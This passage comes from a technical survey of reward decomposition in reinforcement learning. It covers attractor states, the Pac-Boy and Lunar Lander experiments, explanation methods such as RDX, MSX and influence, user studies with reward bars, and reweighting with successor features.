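which holds for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wall scores 2.43 and each direction with fruit scores about 2.36. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the wall scores 0.48 and the fruit 0.53, so the agent goes and eats.

The same problem can occur without a wall. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues place the agent in an open two-by-two square of cells, with eight pieces of fruit around the edge. Two pieces are always right next to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the components' values add up to about 6.21 for eating one of them and about 6.50 for stepping to another cell inside the square. Every cell in the square offers the same choice, so the agent keeps moving from cell to cell instead of eating.

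### Conditions that rule this out

Laroche and colleagues call a state of this kind an attractor. By their definition, a state $s$ is an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_k w_k \max_a Q_k(s,a).$$

The left side is the best total among the agent's available actions, and the right side is the total for doing nothing for one step. An attractor is a state where the agent would choose to stay if it could. When no action lets it stay, it may be forced to leave, or it may wander among several attractors, as in the open square.

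Laroche and colleagues prove two conditions under which attractors cannot occur. One is that no action is worse for any component than losing a turn. They suggest resource scheduling as an example, where each head tracks the progress of one task. Navigation fails this condition because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another, which is worse for the other goal's component than standing still. The two-goal example also fails it, since going to goal 1 rules out reaching goal 2.

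The other condition covers deterministic tasks in which the agent can undo any action with one further action and no reward is negative. There, attractors cannot occur if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With four moves, the limit is one third. In practice, an agent gets stuck only if some action keeps it in place, which uses up one of the moves and relaxes the limit to one half. Both limits make the agent very short-sighted. With a discount factor of one third, a reward on the fifth move is worth about 1% of its full value, compared with 66% at 0.9. And an agent that avoids attractors can still be far from optimal, because all that the conditions ensure is that it keeps making progress towards some goal.

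An agent can also avoid the problem by not adding values. Simpkins and Isbell proposed Arbi-Q, in which the aggregator learns which module to select in each state, and the agent takes that module's highest-valued action. Arbi-Q performed equally well whether its modules learned with Q-learning or Sarsa, and its score didn't fall when the wolf rewards grew tenfold. But someone has to write a separate reward for the aggregator, and Arbi-Q can't choose a compromise, such as an action that is second-best for every module.

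### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues used Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, to test how much these flaws matter in play. The maze has 76 positions. At the start of each game, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a piece of fruit, worth 1 point. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one loses the player 10 points. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a player that moves at random averages about −80.

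The agent had one head for each fruit position and one for each ghost. A fruit head was a table with an entry for each position of Pac-Boy and each move. A ghost head's table also included that ghost's position, which gave 5,776 combinations of the two positions, compared with about $10^{28}$ states in the full game. Training lasted a million steps, and the researchers tested the agent on 80 games after every 20,000 steps.

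With a discount factor of 0.9, the own-optimal heads scored barely better than a simple linear learner. In a recorded game, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close, then dodged it perfectly. The theory predicts that an agent surrounded by fruit will stay put like this. The joint-policy heads, with the same discount factor, came close to the best possible score within 200,000 steps. The random-policy heads rarely ate all the fruit, but they did better than a deep Q-network, which Laroche and colleagues report levelled off at around 20 points.

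The random-policy heads made Pac-Boy too cautious near ghosts. A ghost head of this kind predicts what will happen if Pac-Boy moves at random from now on, and a random walker near a ghost could easily bump into it. Pac-Boy therefore kept away from fruit that it could have reached safely. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an agent that won't cross a bridge for the same reason. If two of the four moves lead off the edge, a random walker has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting three steps, while an agent that walks straight ahead is in no danger. The problem gets worse towards the end of a game, when little fruit is left to outweigh the ghosts. Laroche and colleagues say this is why van Seijen's team rescaled the heads in their Ms. Pac-Man agent based on how much fruit remained.

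Own-optimal heads have the opposite bias. Each ghost head predicts what will happen if Pac-Boy does nothing except avoid that ghost, so a nearby ghost looks dangerous only when Pac-Boy might not escape. With the discount factor lowered to 0.4, own-optimal heads avoided the attractors and had the best results of all, slightly ahead of the joint-policy heads. They also finished games about 20 steps sooner. The low discount factor did little harm because walking to the nearest fruit is nearly the best strategy in this game. It would do more harm in a task that requires planning further ahead.

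Own-optimal heads won narrowly, but the discount factors differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the assumptions. Laroche and colleagues found that joint-policy heads also did slightly better with a discount factor near 0.4, partly because a lower one makes the agent less cautious around ghosts. When all three kinds of head used 0.9, the own-optimal heads were clearly the worst. A mixture of own-optimal heads for the ghosts and joint-policy heads for the fruit did very well even with a high discount factor. Ghosts only repel the agent, so their heads can't leave it stuck between two attractions.

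A further test added random noise to every head's reward on every step. Joint-policy heads with a discount factor of 0.9 did better than own-optimal heads with 0.4, even when the joint-policy heads' noise had 100 times the variance. With a discount factor of 0.4, a piece of fruit that Pac-Boy reaches on the tenth move is worth about 0.0003 points, far less than the noise's standard deviation of at least 0.01. With 0.9, it is worth 0.39. This test also changes the assumption and the discount factor together, but the own-optimal heads couldn't have used 0.9, so the little weight they give to distant rewards is a real drawback of the assumption.

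### Compact heads or correct sums

Joint-policy heads add up correctly, but some methods use own-optimal heads because each own-optimal value depends only on its own component, which makes it easier to learn.

Laroche and colleagues measured the effect of this on a 5 by 5 grid with five pieces of fruit. They calculated exact values for 1,000 random states, then trained one neural network to reproduce the true optimal values and another of the same kind to reproduce the sum of the own-optimal values. An agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value. When the agent used exact values instead of predictions, the true optimal values gave much better play than the sum. With the trained networks, the sum gave better play, because a network could learn these simpler values from 1,000 examples but couldn't learn the true ones well. Giving the network a separate output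 for each fruit sped up learning further. The advantage shrank sharply as the discount factor approached 1, where attractors appear.

Joint-policy values are harder to learn because they depend on everything that influences the agent's behaviour. Suppose a piece of fruit is three moves away and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent goes straight there, the fruit is worth 0.81. If the agent goes for other fruit first and reaches this piece on the ninth move, the same piece is worth 0.43. A head that receives only the agent's position and its own fruit can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to learn one number for both, such as 0.62 if they are equally common. The heads' values then no longer add up to the true total, and the proof that learning reaches the best policy no longer applies.

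The joint-policy heads in Pac-Boy had this limitation, since a fruit head received no information about the ghosts or the other fruit. Laroche and colleagues still always saw learning converge, and the agent played nearly perfectly. Approximate sums were good enough in that game, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will be elsewhere.

| Assumption | Is a small part of the state enough? | Do the values add up? | Main risk |
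|---|---|---|---|
| Own-optimal | Yes, if it determines the component's reward and its own next state | No, they usually add up to too much | The agent gets stuck between goals |
| Random | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for an agent that moves at random | The agent avoids safe actions near danger |
| Joint | Often not, because the agent's behaviour can depend on the whole state | Yes, if the heads receive the whole state | With less than that, learning may not settle or may reach a worse policy |

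HRA and RD2 make different choices here. Van Seijen and colleagues used the own-optimal assumption in HRA's standard target, whereas in RD2 all the heads use the action with the highest sum:

$$y_k = R_k + \gamma\, Q_k\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} \textstyle\sum_j Q_j(s',a')\big).$$

Lin and colleagues chose the joint action so that the optimal Q-values for the total reward would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues, whose method follows RD2's rule, prove that repeated exact updates under this rule bring the expected total return to its optimal value. A neural network makes only approximate updates, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will reach that value.

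RD2's choice also weakens one explanation of its success. Lin and colleagues suggest that RD2 learns quickly because each component depends on only part of the state, so the component's value can too. But when the values describe the joint policy, a component's value can depend on parts of the state that its reward doesn't. In one of their tests, an agent looks for treasure while a monster wanders about. The treasure reward depends only on where the agent and the treasure are. But if the agent takes a detour to avoid the monster, the time it needs to reach the treasure depends on where the monster is, and so does the value of the treasure component. The explanation could still be roughly right in games where such detours are short or rare.

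## What do component values tell a person about an agent's choices?

Van Seijen's team split the reward so that agents would learn faster. Juozapaitis and colleagues split it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another, and their method has become the usual way to explain an action by its expected rewards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found ten that explain actions by expected rewards, eight of which use reward decomposition.

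### Comparing two actions

An agent with four actions and nine components has 36 component values in every state, which is too many to take in at once. Juozapaitis and colleagues narrow the question to a pair of actions. Their reward difference explanation, or RDX, subtracts the component values of a rival action $a_2$ from those of the chosen action $a_1$:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

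A positive difference is a reason for the choice, and a negative one is a reason against it. Suppose a driverless taxi takes a quiet street instead of a main road, and every component has a weight of 1.

| Component | Quiet street minus main road |
|---|---|
| Safety | +5 |
| Fuel | +1 |
| Speed | −3 |
| Comfort | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

A passenger doesn't need all four differences to follow the choice. The two disadvantages add up to 4 points, and the 5 points for safety outweigh them without any help from fuel. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, picks out reasons like this one. Let $d$ be the total size of the disadvantages. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than $d$:

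$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i > d$$

A program can find this set by adding up the advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds $d$. For the taxi, $d$ is 4, so the program stops after adding safety.

The negative part contains just enough disadvantages to show why every reason in the positive part is needed. To find it, the program adds up all the reasons in the positive part except the smallest, which gives a number $v$. It then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$, choosing larger disadvantages when several sets would do. For the taxi, $v$ is 5 − 5 = 0, so either disadvantage is enough and the program picks speed. The full explanation is that the quiet street is safer but slower.

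The explanation can be longer. If the safety advantage were 3.5 points, the taxi would still take the quiet street, with a total of +0.5, but safety alone would no longer outweigh the 4 points of disadvantages. The positive part would then need both safety and fuel, and the number $v$ would be 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The speed disadvantage would exceed $v$ only when combined with comfort, so the explanation would include all four components.

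Both methods first appeared in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018). Its agent collected fruit from eight places on a grid where lightning could strike, so the reward had nine components, one for each place and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving left, and the advantage of 0.14 from a single piece of fruit was enough to outweigh disadvantages of about 0.12. Erwig and colleagues compared every pair of actions under the best policy and found that one component was enough to outweigh the disadvantages in the vast majority of cases.

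A sufficient reason may not be a necessary one. If the taxi's fuel advantage were 4.9 points instead of 1, the MSX would still contain only safety. Yet the taxi would take the quiet street even with the safety component removed, because fuel alone also outweighs the 4 points of disadvantages. To find out whether safety determined the choice, an operator therefore has to recompute the total without it. In the original example, that total is −3, so the taxi would have taken the main road.

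The explanation also depends on how the designers split the reward. If they had divided safety into pedestrians and other vehicles, with an advantage of 2.5 points each, neither would be sufficient alone and the MSX would have to include both, even though the taxi would behave the same way.

### Values that match the agent's behaviour

The differences describe what will follow each action only if every head predicts returns under the joint policy, so Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same learning rule as RD2. They prove that each component's values become correct for the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The proof is complicated by the fact that the action with the highest total keeps changing while the agent learns. They show that these changes stop interfering with learning after a finite number of updates, and that each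 component's values then converge.

They tested the rule on Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold bars, treasure and a monster. The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the true component values. The values from their method came very close to the true ones. HRA's values were far off, and its agent also played badly. In the cell just below a treasure worth 15 points, the agent kept walking into the wall until the episode ended.

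This trap, which Laroche and colleagues described, shows up in the component values. HRA's gold head gives extra value to every move except the one that takes the treasure and ends the episode. Someone who reads these values learns correctly why the agent prefers the wall, but would also expect the agent to collect gold, which it never does. Component values can therefore explain a choice while misleading the reader about its consequences.

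In Lunar Lander, the explanations exposed a problem with the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most when the lander was near the pad, but the MSX instead contained the terms for speed and distance from the pad. These terms are shaping rewards, small extra rewards that designers add to guide an agent while it learns. Most other decisions followed the same pattern. The agent landed safely, but the rewards for landing and not crashing had hardly any effect on its decisions.

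### When a large value has little influence

The RDX needs an alternative action to compare with the chosen one. A robot that can set its motors to any power within a range has infinitely many alternatives, and most of them differ very little from the chosen action. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a measure called influence for such agents.

The measure starts from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the total value fastest. Influence compares this gradient with the one that remains after removing component $i$:

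$$I_i(s) = \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\|$$

Here $a$ is the agent's chosen action, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total value without component $i$, $\lambda$ is a step size, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$, the formula reduces to $\lambda \| w_i \nabla_a Q_i \|$. A component's influence therefore depends on how steeply its weighted value changes around the chosen action, not on how large that value is.

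Suppose the taxi chooses its speed $a$, from 0 (standing still) to 1 (full speed). The fare is worth 50 points at any speed, punctuality is worth $8a$ and safety is worth $-5a^2$. At a speed of 0.5, the fare has by far the largest value, but its slope is 0. The slopes of punctuality and safety are 8 and −5. With $\lambda = 1$, the influences are 0 for the fare, 8 for punctuality and 5 for safety. The fare can't affect the choice of speed because the taxi gets the same fare at every speed.

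MacGlashan and colleagues compare components by dividing each one's influence by the sum of all the influences. They followed these shares through a run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward dominated except at two moments, when the penalty for falling did. The first was when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the second was when it couldn't get past an obstacle and stood still instead of risking a fall. The researchers suggest that the robot might need more exploration if the obstacle is passable.

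In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, averaged over ten training runs. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same with a different algorithm and a different measure, so the result probably depends more on the game's reward than on either method.

The formula approximates a component's true influence, which MacGlashan and colleagues define as how far the best action would move if the component were removed from the reward. Measuring this directly would require training a new agent without each component. The approximation can rank components differently from their true influence. In the taxi example, the best speed is 0.8, where the slopes of punctuality and safety are 8 and −8, so the formula gives them equal influence. But removing safety would shift the best speed by 0.2, to 1, while removing punctuality would shift it by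 0.8, to 0. The slopes must cancel at the best speed, so the formula always gives two opposing components equal influence there, however much their true influence differs.

### The cost of extra heads

MacGlashan and colleagues built their tools on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate how good those actions are. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for behaving somewhat randomly, so that it keeps exploring. Their version, SAC-D, gives the estimating networks a head for each reward component and treats the bonus as one more component.

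The first, naive version of SAC-D misapplied a safeguard in the original algorithm, SAC. Value estimates tend to be too high because the agent favors actions with high estimates, including estimates that are high by mistake. SAC therefore trains two networks to estimate value and uses the lower estimate. The naive version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose one network predicts 10 for delivery and −6 for risk, a total of 4, and the other predicts 7 and −2, a total of 5. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 7 and −6, a total of 1, which is lower than either network's total. The corrected version finds the network with the lower total and uses all of its predictions, in this case 10 and −6.

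Training one head can also worsen another's predictions, because the heads share layers. To limit this, the researchers added CAGrad, an existing technique that adjusts each update to favour the head that would otherwise improve least.

They compared these versions with SAC in eight simulated control tasks and scored ten final policies for each method in each task. All versions used settings that other researchers had published for SAC. The naive version did significantly worse than SAC. The version with both corrections did slightly better than SAC overall and clearly better in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, though its scores varied more overall. CAGrad was essential for Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where SAC-D without it did worse than every other method. The researchers found that Ant episodes rarely ending early led to large errors in the estimates and severe conflicts between the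 heads.

A designer can therefore get component values without making the agent perform worse, but only with some extra engineering. MacGlashan and colleagues weren't trying to beat SAC, and they make no strong claims about when SAC-D would beat it.

### Wrong predictions from a good agent

SAC-D learned to land well in Lunar Lander, so the problem did not show in its score. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predictions with the returns the agent later received. Most matched, but the predictions for the landing reward stayed flat near the end of each episode when they should have kept changing.

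The researchers traced the problem to the simulator, which delays the landing reward for many steps after touchdown. The agent's observations don't change during the delay. They are the same whether the reward is fifty steps away or one, so the agent has to make the same prediction at every step. The researchers added an observation that counts the time since the spacecraft stopped moving, and the predictions improved markedly.

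A second error was visible without any comparison. The crash component can only subtract points, so its value should never be above zero. But once the agent had learned to land, its predictions for this component drifted back and forth across zero. When the researchers forced the predictions to stay negative, the agent didn't learn any better, but its values became easier to interpret.

Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen a more extreme case with HRA, which predicted large positive values for penalties. They traced the error to Adam, the method that adjusted the network's parameters, which could make these predictions slightly positive early in training. HRA's heads then used those predictions in their learning targets, and the error grew.

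An operator could not have seen these errors in an ordinary Q-value, because a total can have either sign. Such errors are easier to find with component values, but there are also more values that can be wrong. The SAC-D agent landed well despite its faulty landing and crash predictions, so good performance doesn't show that component values are accurate. Comparing them with the returns the agent receives is a better check. MacGlashan and colleagues used such comparisons, together with influence, to find that the penalty for falling was limiting exploration in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, and they changed its weight during training.

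### Experiments with people

Experts made the diagnoses above by looking at their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested whether component values also help non-experts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) later published a fuller analysis of the same experiment in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four areas of a map. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants predicted what the tank would attack. They then saw what it did. One group also saw reward bars, which showed the values of six components for each action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect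 the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than people who hadn't. Of the individual groups, only the one that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group.

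Part of this gain may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A quarter of the basic score was for understanding that the agent tries to maximise its score. The tutorial introduced the reward bars as predictions of the agent's future score, so people who saw the bars had almost been told this already. Of the 46 people who mentioned this point, 36 had seen the bars.

But eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties that were too large. Its values for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend unless it had no alternative. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values described the policy it followed in training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. The eight were only a small share of the people who saw the bars, but their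 answers are direct evidence that component values can reveal a fault to a non-expert.

The reward bars didn't generally improve people's predictions of the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group got better over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. At another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was crucial to that choice, and some participants worked this out from the saliency maps. The test was demanding because people saw the explanation for each decision only after predicting it, so the bars could help only if people learned something from them that they could apply to later decisions.

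On a standard questionnaire, participants who had seen the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps. Showing both kinds of explanation added more time to every decision than the sum of what each added alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to judge agents' priorities. In two online experiments, 127 participants judged agents driving a car on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had trained several agents for each game, using different rewards. One car, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of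 reward components, participants decided which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

The researchers varied two things. Half of the groups saw reward bars and the other half didn't. Some groups saw situations that the agent met often, while others saw a policy summary, a selection of situations in which the agent's choice mattered most. In both games, people with reward bars judged the agents' priorities significantly better. The policy summaries helped people without bars in Ms. Pac-Man, but overall they added nothing significant for people who had them. They may have helped when two priorities were close. For the fast car, participants got the following shares of the comparisons right:

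| Situations shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 18% | 44% |
| Policy summary | 26% | 55% |

Participants with reward bars didn't feel as much better informed as they were. In the motorway task, confidence and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, every group with bars or a summary gave slightly higher ratings than the group with neither. People with bars were much better at judging the agents than people who had only watched a summary, but they were about as satisfied, so satisfaction ratings didn't reflect most of the benefit.

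The size of that benefit is less certain because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the bars unusually well. The bars show the agent's expected reward for each component, and the questions were about components. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment is also partly circular, because the researchers judged each agent's preferences from its behaviour and its Q-values, and the bars displayed those same Q-values. The agents in both experiments used HRA's learning rule, so the bars showed what each component could earn if it alone controlled the agent. People may therefore have learned to identify the agents' priorities correctly from values that mispredicted the rewards the agents would receive.

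A follow-up, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), combined the bars with two short sequences shown side by side. One followed the car after its chosen action. In the other, the researchers made the car take its second-best action and then let it drive as usual for a few steps. In two user studies, people ranked the agents' preferences better when they saw both the sequences and the bars than when they saw either alone. The sequences show what would happen after each action, and the bars show how much the agent expects to gain from it, so people can check one against the other.

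These experiments support the conclusion that people who see component values can better describe an agent and judge its priorities. The one experiment that tested whether they could predict the agent's next move found no general improvement.

### Components from a language model

The methods so far need an agent with a head for each component, and most existing agents lack these heads. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using a language model that can read the reward code. A user asks a question about a trained agent in ordinary English. If the question is about the agent's expected reward, the language model identifies the meaningful parts of the code and rewrites it to return each part separately. A simulator then runs the agent's policy forward and records the reward from each component at every step. The language model describes the resulting charts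 in words.

The main advantage of measuring component returns in a simulator is that nobody has to retrain the agent. The returns also come from the agent's actual policy, so they avoid the errors that learned value heads make. However, they are only as accurate as the simulator, and a single simulated future doesn't show the average over all possible ones.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps in a set of four connected water tanks. The reward penalises wrong water levels in the two lower tanks and abrupt changes to the pumps. For one decision, the explanation showed that the agent first corrected the level in the second tank and then worked on both. Users can also ask about alternatives, and when the researchers requested the opposite behaviour, the first tank's level no longer moved briefly in the wrong direction. However, the second tank's level did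 so more, and overall control became worse. An operator might not have guessed that the two aims were linked this way.

The language model chose the right type of explanation for about 97% of 90 test questions. The researchers judged the content of the explanations by examining examples, so the result shows that the system can produce sensible explanations but not that operators understand the agent better. The rewriting step can also introduce errors. A program can check that the new components add up to the original reward at every step, but it wouldn't catch a component with a misleading name.

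### From component values to objectives

A row of component values may not show an agent's objectives, even when the values are accurate. For example, the taxi's safety bar can be the longest even if safety is not its main objective.

A component can have a high value because a lot of its reward is available. Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents earned 1 point for a normal pellet, 5 for a power pellet and at least 20 for a blue ghost. With equal weights on the components, the agent still concentrated on normal pellets, because the maze contains so many of them. A person couldn't have learned this from the points for each event or the weights. The RDX removes any reward that is the same for both actions, so it is a better guide to a particular choice than the raw values. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, however, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they couldn't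 make that comparison.

Component values also describe the reward that people supplied, which may not be what they wanted. Suppose the taxi's designers label one component "safety", but it penalizes only the collisions that the bumper detects, and the bumper misses light scrapes. The agent learns from the numerical penalties, not the label. A high safety value then means that the agent expects few detected collisions, and it could still scrape parked cars often without lowering that value.

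Even people who know what an agent is rewarded for may misjudge what it will learn to do. In a user study reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants tried to pick the reward functions that would lead to better policies. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% of them did no better than chance, and the average success rate was 65%. The average rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with human preferences between behaviours. The participants weren't shown component values, but anyone who uses such values to predict behaviour in a new situation has to make a similar inference from rewards to actions.

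MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are an agent's estimates and may be wrong. Even a wrong estimate can explain a choice if the agent acts on it, as HRA did when it walked into the wall. How closely an agent's actions depend on its values varies with the learning method. An agent like the one Juozapaitis and colleagues trained picks the action with the highest total, so the RDX contains the numbers that determined the choice. In SAC-D, a separate network chooses the action, but the component values are used to train that network, so its choices still depend fairly closely on them.

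Other methods train the policy on observed returns, making an action more likely if good results followed it and less likely if bad results did. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour is then less closely tied to the component values. Designers could add heads to such an agent only to predict each component, and the agent might choose the same actions whether those predictions were right or wrong. In that case, comparing the predictions with observed returns would show whether they were accurate, but even accurate predictions wouldn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

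## What happens when the weights on the components are changed?

Someone who learns from the component values that an agent is too cautious may want to lower the weight on risk. One way is to keep the values the agent has learned, multiply them by the new weights and find the action with the highest total. The other is to let the agent continue learning under the new weights, so that its behaviour and values adapt. Recomputing the totals takes only a few multiplications, but it can give a different answer from retraining.

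### Old values under new weights

At the delivery robot's junction, the short route had values of 10 for delivery and −4 for risk, and the long route had 8 and −1. With a weight of $w$ on delivery and 1 on risk, the short route is worth $10w - 4$ and the long one $8w - 1$, so the robot switches to the short route once $w$ passes 1.5. Keeping the delivery weight at 1 and lowering the risk weight below two thirds has the same effect, because the robot's choice depends only on the ratio between the two weights.

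This kind of forecast can be wrong when later decisions matter. Suppose the robot carries several parcels, and turning right takes it to a second junction. There it can choose a slow lane or a fast lane. The table shows the values from the first junction.

| Plan | Delivery value | Risk value | Total | Total with delivery weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | −2 | 6 | 22 |
| Right, then slow lane | 6 | −1 | 5 | 17 |
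| Right, then fast lane | 10 | −6 | 4 | 24 |

With both weights at 1, the robot would choose the slow lane at the second junction, so its learned values for turning right are 6 and −1. Their sum is lower than the total for turning left, so the robot turns left. If an operator triples the weight on delivery and recomputes the totals, turning left still has the higher total, 22 to 17. But a robot retrained with the new weights would turn right and take the fast lane, for a total of 24. Reweighting the old values can't reveal this option because the values for turning right were learned for the slow lane.

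MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Reweighting is still a reasonable first step. If the component values are accurate for the old policy, an agent that acts on the recomputed totals does at least as well under the new weights as one that keeps the old policy. This guarantee doesn't apply to HRA's standard heads, because each one estimates values for a different policy.

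Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between reweighting and retraining in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*. They used data from 95 matches in Japan's top league to estimate the value of the actions open to all 22 players. Each value has three components, which they weighted by hand: shots (1), possessions that end outside the attacking third without a shot (−0.5), and time with the ball in that third (0.2). An analyst can enter other weights to see which passes or runs would rank higher, but Ide and colleagues call this a "sensitivity analysis" of fixed values, not an estimate for a new policy. The values describe how play continued in the recorded matches. If a team cared more about shots, it would pass differently and its opponents would defend differently, so play might not continue in the same way.

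### Storing several policies

An agent can prepare for new weights by learning several policies in advance and storing the component values of each. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for agents whose goals change while their environment stays the same. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features $\phi$, which play the role of components. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of these features:

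$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Each entry $\psi_i^\pi$ is the policy's value for reward component $i$, so the policy's total value under any weights $w$ is the weighted sum $Q_w^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi_i^{\pi}(s,a)$.

When the weights change, the agent computes this total for every action under every stored policy $\pi_j$, and takes the action with the highest number:

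$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j\, Q_w^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. Suppose the robot in the larger town has also stored a policy that takes the fast lane. When the weight on delivery triples, the old policy gives 17 for turning right, but the fast-lane policy gives 24. Both give 22 for turning left, so the robot turns right without any new training.

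Barreto and colleagues prove that, under the new weights, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. It can be better than all of them, because the agent can follow one policy in one part of town and another elsewhere. If the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.1 points could make it up to 2 points worse.

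The combined policy may still be worse than the best one for the new weights. Suppose a robot serves customers A and B and has stored one policy for each. One road leads straight to A and earns 10 points for A's component, and another earns 10 for B's. A third road leads to a junction where the robot can earn 7 points for A, 7 for B, or 6 for each by serving both. With equal weights of 1, the third road is best because serving both customers earns 12. But each stored policy would serve only its own customer there and earn 7, so the robot takes one of the direct roads and earns 10.

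A second theorem limits this loss according to how close the new weights are to weights the agent has already trained on:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ are the weights for stored policy $j$, the double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the feature vector. If $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, the values are exact, the discount factor is 0.9 and the nearest trained weights are 0.1 away, the loss is at most 2 points. The highest possible return with a weight vector of length 1 is 10, so the bound allows a noticeable loss even when the trained weights are nearby.

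In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) proved that the combined policy is optimal for any linear weighting if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, meaning that they include a best policy for each weighting. Their algorithm builds this set by training policies at the weights where the best stored policy changes.

In the example with two customers, the method starts with the policies for A and B. If the weights add up to 1, the best stored policy changes when each weight is 0.5, where both policies are worth 5 points. Training at those weights finds the policy that serves both customers, which is worth 6. The best policy now changes at two points, where the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6. Training there finds nothing better, so the set is complete. A realistic task may need many more policies, but the agent doesn't always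 have to learn them all. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small test where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, generalised policy improvement over three stored policies reproduced the whole set.

The approach also works well when the guarantees are incomplete. Barreto and colleagues tested it on a sequence of 250 tasks in which an agent collected three types of object in four rooms, and the points for each type changed every 20,000 steps. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained to reach four of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other eight as it practised.

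These results cover only new weights on the same components in the same environment. If no component measures noise, for example, changing the weights cannot make the robot quieter, no matter how many policies it has stored.

### The last pellets in Ms. Pac-Man

The HRA agent for Ms. Pac-Man shows how a weight that works well for most of a task can fail near its end. In an early version, van Seijen and colleagues used multipliers of 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. The agent's scores rose quickly to about 10,000 points, then started to fall. The researchers examined its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. Once only a few pellets remained, the combined values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the pellets' values. As the agent learned more, ghosts kept it away from the last pellets more easily.

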